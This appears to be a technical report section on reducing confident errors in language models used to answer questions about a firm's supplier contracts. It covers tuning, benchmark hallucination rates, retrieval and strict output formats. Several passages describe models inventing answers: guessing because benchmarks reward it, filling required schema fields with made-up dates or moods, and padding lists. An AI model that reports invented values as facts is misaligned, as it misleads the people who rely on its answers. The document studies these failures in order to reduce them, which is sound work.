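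The format around a question also affects how often a model makes confident errors. Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which uses standard markers to separate the user's text from the model's. When Huang and colleagues removed the template and gave three tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B. These counts are still 4.1 to 13.7 times those of the base models. Removing the template eliminated between 49% and 85% of the increase over the base models, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that most of the overconfidence comes from the changed weights. People who use commercial assistants usually can't remove the template.

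The same paper tested five defences that need no retraining, using 4,422 questions and a tuned LLaMA-3-8B that made 324 confident errors on them.

| Defence | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that tells the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Self-correction, in which the model reconsiders its answer in a second turn | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| A vote among ten sampled answers | 6.8% | 97.4% |
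| A decoding method that contrasts intermediate and late layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Withholding answers whose probabilities are spread out | 4.8% | 97.0% |

Only three of the five kept at least 97% of the right answers, although the paper's text says all five did. The cautious prompt removed 18 of the 324 confident errors, but also over a third of the model's right answers. Self-correction did even worse on the related LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping only 1.9% of the right answers.

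Self-correction gives the model no new evidence, so if it has misread a clause, it will probably misread it again. The second turn may catch an arithmetic slip, but it also suggests that the first answer was wrong, and a weak model tends to respond by changing it. A larger model may handle both instructions better than an 8-billion-parameter one. The table covers only confident errors, and the defences may remove more of the unsure ones. But confident errors get past a confidence filter, and the best defence here left more than nine in ten of them in place.

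### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace much of this confidence to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Developers who train and select models for high scores on these benchmarks therefore end up with models that guess.

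Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 text mistakenly prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75.) An operator can choose t by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong renewal date does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, t should be 0.9.

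The rule helps only if the model's confidence is calibrated. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, tuned Mistral-7B was right about 75% of the time when its confidence was 0.95 or more. If it answered whenever its confidence was above a threshold of 0.9, it would answer all those questions and lose an average of 1.5 points on each, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5. The base version, right 96% of the time at the same confidence, would gain 0.6 points. Putting the threshold in a prompt also doesn't change the model's weights, so a model whose training rewarded guessing may go on guessing.

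A model's tendency to answer or abstain can be measured before it writes anything. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. One set pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer, much like asking about the renewal clause in a contract that has none. Just before a model produced its first token, the researchers compared the scores of the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

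On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Yet the same difference in scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. That is far better than the 0.51 for semantic entropy, but semantic entropy was used to detect wrong answers, not unanswerable questions. The contract system may therefore be better at reporting a missing clause than at detecting that it has misread one.

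### Reasoning effort

More reasoning lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. This should help with faulty inferences, such as a miscalculated renewal date. But it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the prompt, and a model that starts from the wrong clause can reason correctly from there and still get the wrong date.

Raising the effort setting brings only a small gain on questions of pure recall. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 77% at the "high" setting, 78% at "xhigh" and 79% at "max". Subtracting the benchmark's net scores from these figures shows that the model answered about 13%, 13% and 12% of the questions wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even frontier models failed to abstain consistently, and neither larger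 models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

### Choosing a model

Changing the model makes far more difference than changing its settings. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced that set with 3,000 questions after removing those that were too easy. Models answer without tools such as web search, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

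Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to half of the questions it failed to get right. It does not mean that half of all its answers are false. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

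Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the current version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It failed to answer 21 in 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the second-highest accuracy, and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The most knowledgeable models still guess wrong on more than half of the questions they fail.

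Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon is also at 4%. Whatever Carbon's accuracy, a 4% rate means it answered at most 4 questions in 100 wrongly. But LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much.

Results from September 2026 on the original questions show most clearly how caution reduces coverage. The figures for Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The published accuracies and hallucination rates imply the following outcomes per 100 questions.

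| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |

Argon gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as Astra, but also 13 fewer right ones. Their net scores were almost equal, 42 and 43, because the benchmark subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, where each error subtracts 9 points, Argon would score about −18 and Astra about −107. Argon is much the better choice for an operator who gives errors that much weight, although a system that declined every question would score zero and beat both.

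Models have improved on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025, compared with 42 or 43 on the same version ten months later. But a newer model may guess more than the one it replaces. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 73% instead of 64%, and its net score didn't change. An operator who upgrades to a model with a better overall score should therefore count wrong answers again before relying on it.

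These rates don't predict how often a model will misread a contract, because the benchmark measures recall and the firm's system supplies the relevant text. They are still a reason for the firm to test, on a few hundred of its own contracts, whether a candidate model invents a notice period when a contract has none.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can alter behavior that a prompt can't. Examples of good answers can teach a model the firm's vocabulary, how to quote properly and when to reply "not stated in the contract". But tuning can also make a model worse. The five tuned models in *The Alignment Paradox* were overconfident and 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base versions.

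Huang and colleagues blame part of the overconfidence on direct preference optimisation, a common tuning method. It shows the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises the loss:

−ln σ(βΔ)

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, β is a positive constant, and Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps increasing Δ. Even if the model doesn't know the fact in question, training can still increase Δ by making the model more certain.

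The proposed remedy caps the gap at 3.8 when the original model's next-token prediction is certain, and lowers the cap as uncertainty grows. In a test on Mistral-7B, standard tuning led to 2,409 confident errors after eight passes through the training data, while the capped version led to 1,559, a reduction of 35.3%. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because standard tuning produced only 1,630 confident errors after a single pass. The cap mostly prevented damage from the later passes, and reduced confident errors by just 2.4% after one pass. A firm that tunes a model should therefore count confident errors after each pass and be ready to stop early.

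Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide whether a model should answer, without changing the model's weights. The network read the activity of the components that most affected that choice, typically about 5% of the total. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which a firm that rents a model through a commercial service doesn't normally have.

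Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model the contents of contracts. A model that has learned last year's renewal dates may keep giving them after a signed amendment changes them, and the firm can't look up a date in the weights and correct it.

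## Restricting the model to a narrow set of sources

The firm can put the relevant contract text in the prompt with each question instead of training a model on its contracts. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. To keep the answers current, the firm only has to add each new amendment to the document store. But the search can fail to find the right text, and the model can misread the text even when the search succeeds.

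### From the question to a supported answer

Suppose an employee asks for the last day the firm can stop its contract with Norwell Packaging, an invented supplier, from renewing. Clause 14.2 of the 2023 contract requires 90 days' written notice before the term ends. A 2025 amendment raises this to 120 days, and a schedule gives the end of the term as 31 March 2027. The right answer is 1 December 2026, which the system can reach in seven steps.

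1. Limit the permitted questions. The system accepts questions about dates, notice periods and prices, and turns away questions such as whether the firm should renew.
2. Choose trusted documents. The firm keeps a register of signed contracts and amendments that records which terms are in force. Drafts, emails and the supplier's website stay out.
3. Retrieve the relevant passages. Software selects Norwell's documents and searches them for text about renewal.
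4. Remove the rest, including other suppliers' contracts and clauses that an amendment has replaced.
5. Tell the model to answer only from the supplied text.
6. Require a location for each claim, here the amendment for the 120 days and the schedule for the end date.
7. Allow "not stated in the contract" as an answer.

Software and office procedure carry out the first four steps. The last three are instructions that a model might not follow, but an output format with a field for each quotation makes a missing location easy to notice.

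The search in step 3 usually compares meanings as well as words. A separate model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage p is:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the numbers' overall size. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The system passes the highest-scoring passages to the model.

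This score measures only resemblance. The old 90-day clause and the 120-day amendment have almost the same wording, so they get almost the same score. The formula doesn't account for which of them is in force, so that information has to come from the register.

### How the Norwell answer can go wrong

| Failure | What happens | Answer given | Can someone with only the supplied text notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
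| The search misses the right clause | It returns a clause on early termination, which needs 60 days' notice | 30 January 2027 | Only by noticing that the clause isn't about renewal |
| The search returns an outdated version | The 2023 clause arrives without the amendment | 31 December 2026 | No |
| The passages are insufficient | The amendment arrives without the schedule, and the model assumes that the term ends with the calendar year | 2 September 2026 | Yes, because the end date has no source |
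| The model's memory overrides the text | The model uses 30 days, a common notice period | 1 March 2027 | Yes |
| The model misreads or miscites | It has the right passages but cites clause 14.2, which specifies 90 days | 1 December 2026, with the wrong source | Yes |

The outdated clause is the most dangerous case. The quotation is exact and the arithmetic is right, yet the firm gives notice a month too late. The invented end date does much less harm, since acting on it would only make the firm give notice early.

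Retrieval is more likely to fail on questions that draw on several passages. The Norwell answer depends on the renewal clause, the amendment and the schedule. If the search finds each of them 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all three only 86% of the time (0.95³). The model would then be missing at least one passage for about one such question in seven.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

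When a source lacks the requested fact, the model's response depends heavily on its instructions. *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test run in September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, used 42 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair were identical except that one lacked the row containing the requested fact. Both also contained a decoy, such as an old price when the requested fact was the current price. Sixteen models performed the extraction task with and without an instruction not to guess and to return an empty value for anything not on the page.

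The models invented a value for 70.7% of the missing facts without the instruction and 20.2% with it. Invented values fell from 30 out of 36 to 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 14 to 1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Firecrawl, a paid specialised extraction service, received the same instruction and still invented 24 values out of 36. Each system ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. The scores also cover only pages where the fact was missing, so they don't measure how often the models that invented fewer values left out facts that were on the page.

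This effect is much larger than the one Huang and colleagues found for a cautious prompt, which removed under 6% of a model's confident errors. The models and scoring differ, but the gap may also exist because Huang's model answered from memory and had nothing to check its answer against, whereas an extraction model has the page in its prompt and can search it for the field. That makes "not stated" a more useful option in the contract system than in a general chatbot.

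Long inputs make it harder to establish that a fact is missing, because the model has to rule out more text. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests models with 204 questions about metrics that the target document doesn't contain. It uses long bodies of text at the beginning, middle and end of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once). GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 in only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, though it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. These averages show that strong models differ a lot on a task that the contract firm would give them every day, but they don't separate the effect of length from a general tendency to guess.

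A rough calculation shows how much missing text could matter to the firm. Suppose that the model misreads 1% of the questions for which it has all the necessary text, and that any value it invents is wrong. For 10,000 questions before any further checks, the results would be as follows.

| Questions with all the text they need | Chance of inventing a value when text is missing | Answers given | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
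|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 70% | 9,760 | 652 | 6.7% |
| 92% | 20% | 9,360 | 252 | 2.7% |
| 98% | 20% | 9,840 | 138 | 1.4% |

The 70% and 20% are close to the averages in the marketplace test, which used decoys meant to mislead, so the firm's own figures could be lower. In the second row, 160 of the 252 wrong answers come from the 8% of questions with missing text. Even a model that never misread anything would still give those 160 wrong answers. Improving the search from 92% to 98% removes more errors than perfect reading would, and also lets the system answer more questions.

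### Documents the model has never seen

A model given the right text still has everything it learned in training, and the two can interfere. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemoReason* with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and 12 questions about each. They made ten invented versions of every article by replacing its names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version coherent. For example, if an article mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. The questions required the same steps in every version, so a model relying only on the text should have done equally well on every version.

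All nine models did worse on the invented versions. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell only 3.4 percentage points, from 95.7% to 92.3%, but its error rate rose by a factor of almost 1.8, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the new details, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at both medium and high.

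The models rarely failed reasoning questions by ignoring the text and giving the answer they remembered from the real article. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer about an invented article matched the right answer for the original, and found a match in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions that a model failed. Familiarity helps models reason about a text, but the experiment doesn't identify how. Real names may make it easier to keep track of who did what.

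So the crude form of override, in which a model gives a remembered fact instead of the one in the document, seems to be rare. But the test would not have detected the 30-day error in the Norwell example. A model learns to assume the usual notice period from thousands of contracts, so there is no single original whose answer a checker could look for.

The drop in accuracy matters more to the firm than the copying rate. The firm's contracts are private, so they are like the invented articles to the model, and accuracy measured on well-known public documents will probably overstate how well the model reads them. A contract that combines a large supplier's published standard terms with a few negotiated changes may be harder still. When the researchers replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the replaced share approached half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced.

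The results also support asking simple questions. On the invented articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 41 questions whose answer had changed and that only required finding a stated fact, compared with 102 on arithmetic, 87 on dates and durations, and 136 on other inferences. The firm could therefore ask the model for the notice period and the end of the term, then use ordinary code to do the subtraction.

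### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

Legal research tools were among the first commercial products to depend on this method, and some providers advertised that retrieval avoided hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve cases and statutes from the companies' own databases. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 alone, but each still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. The tested products date from 2024, and the models behind such tools have improved a great deal since.

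Later evidence comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 come from the Stanford-led study. A second model adds two follow-up questions to each opening question, so every conversation has three turns, and the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

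An automated judge extracts claims from the answers, finds each cited source on the web and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is incorrect or the source doesn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole response. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of programming responses, that failed for the two models that were tested both with and without web search.

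| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and helped both models greatly on research and medicine. Rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but these increases could easily be chance, given at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses for each rate. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes both models as hallucinating about 30% of the time with search, which understates GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of 38.2%.

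The judge makes mistakes too. When assessing whether a source supported a claim, it agreed with the shared verdict of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That comparison covered only ten responses about academic research, containing just over 120 claims in total. The large effects of search far exceed this uncertainty, but a difference of a few points between two models may not.

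In the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from unsupported content. Search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT's. A program that only checked for bad references would therefore catch at most about a quarter of Opus's hallucinated claims and an eighth of GPT's.

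Part of the cause was that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDF files from the links their searches returned. This is another form of the problem of insufficient passages, in which the model has only a fragment of a relevant document and fills in the details. A contract firm can have the same problem with scanned agreements, so it should check that its software has extracted readable text from every page before adding a document to the register.

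Claude also cited encyclopaedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. The benchmark paper suggests that this may explain part of the difference in unsupported content. A firm that selects the documents itself doesn't leave this choice to the model.

Outside programming, hallucination rates rose with follow-up questions, apparently because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell as requests narrowed from building something to fixing a function. These findings suggest that the contract system should treat each question separately, with fresh text and no earlier answers in the prompt, and should keep the questions specific.

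In a further experiment, the researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure real ones. The training data probably contains some trace of a real but little-known item, enough to make a guess seem plausible. By the same reasoning, the contract system may correctly decline a question about a supplier that doesn't exist but still guess about a real supplier whose schedule is missing.

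These percentages do not predict how the model will perform for the contract firm. The benchmark requires long, detailed answers on specialist subjects, allows searches of the open web and dates from early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models. Short questions are far easier: GPT-5 Thinking with search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of brief factual questions in which an estimated 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Extracting a notice period from a supplied clause is closer to SimpleQA than to writing a cited essay on medical guidelines. But each contract answer also contains a quotation, so the finding that correct references often fail to support the claim applies directly.

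### The cost of a narrower set

Every filter that keeps misleading text away from the model can also keep out text it needs. If someone filed the Norwell contract under the name of its parent company, a search restricted to Norwell finds nothing. If the system passes on only the three best-matching passages, the schedule with the energy exception to the price cap may not be among them, and the model then cannot discover the exception.

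For many contracts, the firm does not have to select passages. A 40-page agreement has perhaps 20,000 words, which current models can process at once, so the system can supply the whole contract with its amendments and exclude only other documents. This prevents most omissions caused by the search, but it brings back decoys such as the early-termination clause, and the long-context results suggest that some models handle them much better than others. The firm can compare the two methods by running a few hundred questions with selected passages and again with the whole contract, then counting errors and abstentions.

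The wording of an abstention also matters. "Not stated in the contract" is a claim about the contract, and it is false if the search missed the clause. An employee who reads it might conclude that the Norwell contract needs no notice and let it renew. When the model has seen only selected passages, "not found in the passages searched" is more accurate, and the employee can see that the contract itself still needs checking. The system should log the two replies separately, because a rise in the second points to a fault in the search.

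Even careful narrowing does not correct a document that is wrong or out of date. Suppose 1% of the firm's questions concern a term changed by an amendment that was never filed in the register. The system could then give up to 100 wrong answers a month, each quoting a genuine clause word for word. The remedy is for whoever signs an amendment to file it in the register the same day, and for someone to compare the register regularly with the legal department's records.

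## Requiring a strict output format

Once good filing and retrieval have controlled what the model reads, a strict output format controls the form of its answer, so the firm's software can find the renewal date in a labelled field instead of searching a paragraph for it. Most systems use JSON, a text notation for named fields and their values. A schema specifies the fields and marks which ones an answer must contain.

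### How constrained decoding works

A prompt can only request this form, whereas constrained decoding enforces it by limiting which tokens the model can choose. Software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow any partial output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes the two usual ways to represent these rules. The program Outlines builds a finite automaton, a map of states and the moves permitted from each, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars. Generation then repeats four steps for every token.

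1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, as it always does.
2. The grammar marks the tokens that could continue a valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and then picks a token.

An allowed token with probability p therefore ends up with probability p/Z. Suppose the model has reached a field for the notice period in days, which must be a whole number, and the right answer is 120. (For simplicity, each number here is one token.)

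| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 120 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.40 |
| ninety | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| about | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Z is 0.75. After the rescaling, the wrong number is still one and a half times as likely as the right one.

If generation runs to the end, the grammar guarantees only that the output is valid JSON and obeys every rule the software compiled into it. The guarantee fails if the output reaches its length limit halfway through an object, and it doesn't cover schema rules that the software doesn't support. The rules may also accept impossible values. For example, a common pattern for dates requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, so it accepts 31 February. The grammar also doesn't check whether the values match the contract.

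### A valid answer with the wrong date

Suppose clause 9.1 of a contract reads "This agreement renews on 31 March 2027", and the system returns this answer:

```json
{
  "renewal_date": "2027-06-30",
  "quote": "This agreement renews on 31 March 2027"
}
```

Both fields are present, the date is in the right format and the quotation is exact. Software that checks only the schema would accept the answer and put the wrong date in the firm's calendar.

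In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested how often models fill a schema with correct values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the output with a reference answer. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents converted to text and 115 meeting transcripts. Every model produced schema-valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right overall. The best score was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings, where the texts were much longer. In one meeting, the participants set a target market of "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35".

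Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap between form and content. A value counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so "First of December" is wrong when the reference has "December 1st". A softer score that credits shared words raises GPT-5.4 from 79.8% to 86.9%, but it also gives partial credit to wrong values such as "25 to 35". The true share of correct values probably lies between the two scores. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones should do better.

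In those tests the schema was only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also ran three models on the meeting transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema.

| Model | Valid JSON, prompt only | Valid JSON, enforced | Value accuracy, prompt only | Value accuracy, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.237 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.773 | 0.869 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
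| GPT-5.4 | 0.869 | 0.808 | 0.180 | 0.173 |

Enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.007 and +0.033. The gains seem to come from more outputs being valid, because the benchmark scores every value in an invalid output as zero. Dividing each accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives 0.28 in both modes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.25 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 0.21 in both for GPT-5.4. Enforcement fixed some invalid outputs but left the values in valid outputs about as accurate as before. With 115 transcripts and three models, the comparison could easily have missed small effects.

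### A required field with nothing to put in it

A strict format can also cause errors. Suppose a contract has no renewal clause, but the schema requires a renewal date. For that field, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "null", the JSON word for an empty value, 0.06 to the quotation mark that would open a date, and 0.04 to other tokens. The grammar allows only the quotation mark, so its probability rises from 0.06 to 1. The model must then write a date, and it picks a plausible one, perhaps the date of signature. If the schema also allowed null, the model would leave the field empty about 94% of the time (0.90 / 0.96).

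*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that had no answer. Thirteen models were shown a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and were asked what people thought of the post. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the percentage of responses that invented a reaction.

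| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open-weight models | 65 to 100 | 60 to 100 | 100 |

Haiku and Opus scored low on required fields because they mostly broke the format and refused in prose. They could do this because the test only requested the format, whereas constrained decoding would have enforced it. When Usman enforced the format on five of the open-weight models, they invented a reaction in at least 98% of trials, with or without the way out.

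In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials it chose a mood such as "frustrated" from a closed list, but it never invented a quotation, because a free-text field let it write "no quote available". A date field, like the closed list, has no room for a caveat. "Frustrated" is arguably a reasonable guess for an urgent ticket from a repeat caller, but the form records it as a fact.

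A prompt instruction may not help either. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer a mood cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models Usman tested, though each had only ten trials.

Some prompts require the model to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a required field they can't extract with a default value or, if the field has a fixed list of options, the first option. If a system for reading contracts used that rule and its first option for renewal was "renews automatically", it would report automatic renewal for every contract that doesn't mention renewal.

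Lists have the same problem if the schema sets a minimum length. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models 558 documents and asked for items such as the requests in an email. When a document contained fewer items than the minimum of three or five, 34.5% of lists were too long even if the minimum wasn't stated. The share rose to 55.4% when the schema showed the minimum and to 90.1% when the minimum was enforced. Allowing "N/A" as an entry under enforcement lowered it only to 51.0%. For an email with one request, a model listed the request, a remark about the accounting group and "Thanks, Alan". All three lines are in the email, so searching the source for each entry would not catch the padding.

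Automatic retries made this worse. Many software libraries send a failed output back to the model with the error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were shorter than the minimum, the share of overlong lists from Qwen3.5-9B rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. The contract firm can safely retry when an answer is missing a bracket. But if the answer failed because it had no date, sending back an error message that says a date is required will probably make the model supply one.

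### Large schemas and provider limits

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the firm's own task. It gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 35 PDF files with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Ten of the files were credit agreements, averaging 137 pages, from which the models had to extract 13 fields. With the schema in the prompt, the four OpenAI and Google models got between 81% and 87% of those fields right. Anthropic's two models got none because its service accepted no more than 100 pages at the time.

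Across all the documents, 51% of the outputs were valid. The researchers then switched on each provider's structured-output mode, which uses constrained decoding, and validity fell to 37%, mainly because the providers supported only part of the schema language. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only in the prompt. No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema in either mode.

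The effect on content was mixed. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, and Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may compete with attention to the document. But an invalid output counts as a failure on every field, so invalid outputs on two agreements could account for the whole drop. The other three models' scores on the same agreements changed by less than four points, and two of them rose. On research papers, enforcement raised GPT-5.2's score from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5's from zero to 32.3%.

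A contract answer needs only a few fields, so the schema's size shouldn't be a problem. The firm still has to confirm that its provider accepts the schema, and check again after changing models.

### When enforcement helps and when it hurts

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes a model's answers worse. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without enforcement, between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs were valid; with it, all were. Content accuracy also rose, from 0.771 to 0.986 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Some models had written prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and the grammar forced them to write numbers, which were correct. But when a task required both a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with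 or without enforcement. Another model produced a correctly formatted email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, a single failure changes a model's validity rate by seven percentage points.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the opposite with three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The main experiment produced 15,000 outputs for arithmetic, logic and similar problems in five output modes. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field, rather than asking for JSON in the prompt, raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

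Much of the conflict comes from how the papers score malformed outputs. The prompt-only score of 19.7% includes correct answers that Ray's scoring recovered from malformed JSON. Ordinary software would have rejected those outputs, and counting them as failures lowers the score to 12.0%, only one percentage point above the score with enforcement. Whether enforcement looks harmful can therefore depend on whether the scoring recovers answers from malformed outputs.

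A proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, makes the case for enforcement. Let P be the probability that the model gives the right answer in the required form, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the sums of allowed probability at each token of that answer. With enforcement the probability becomes:

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Every Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the right answer and that the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

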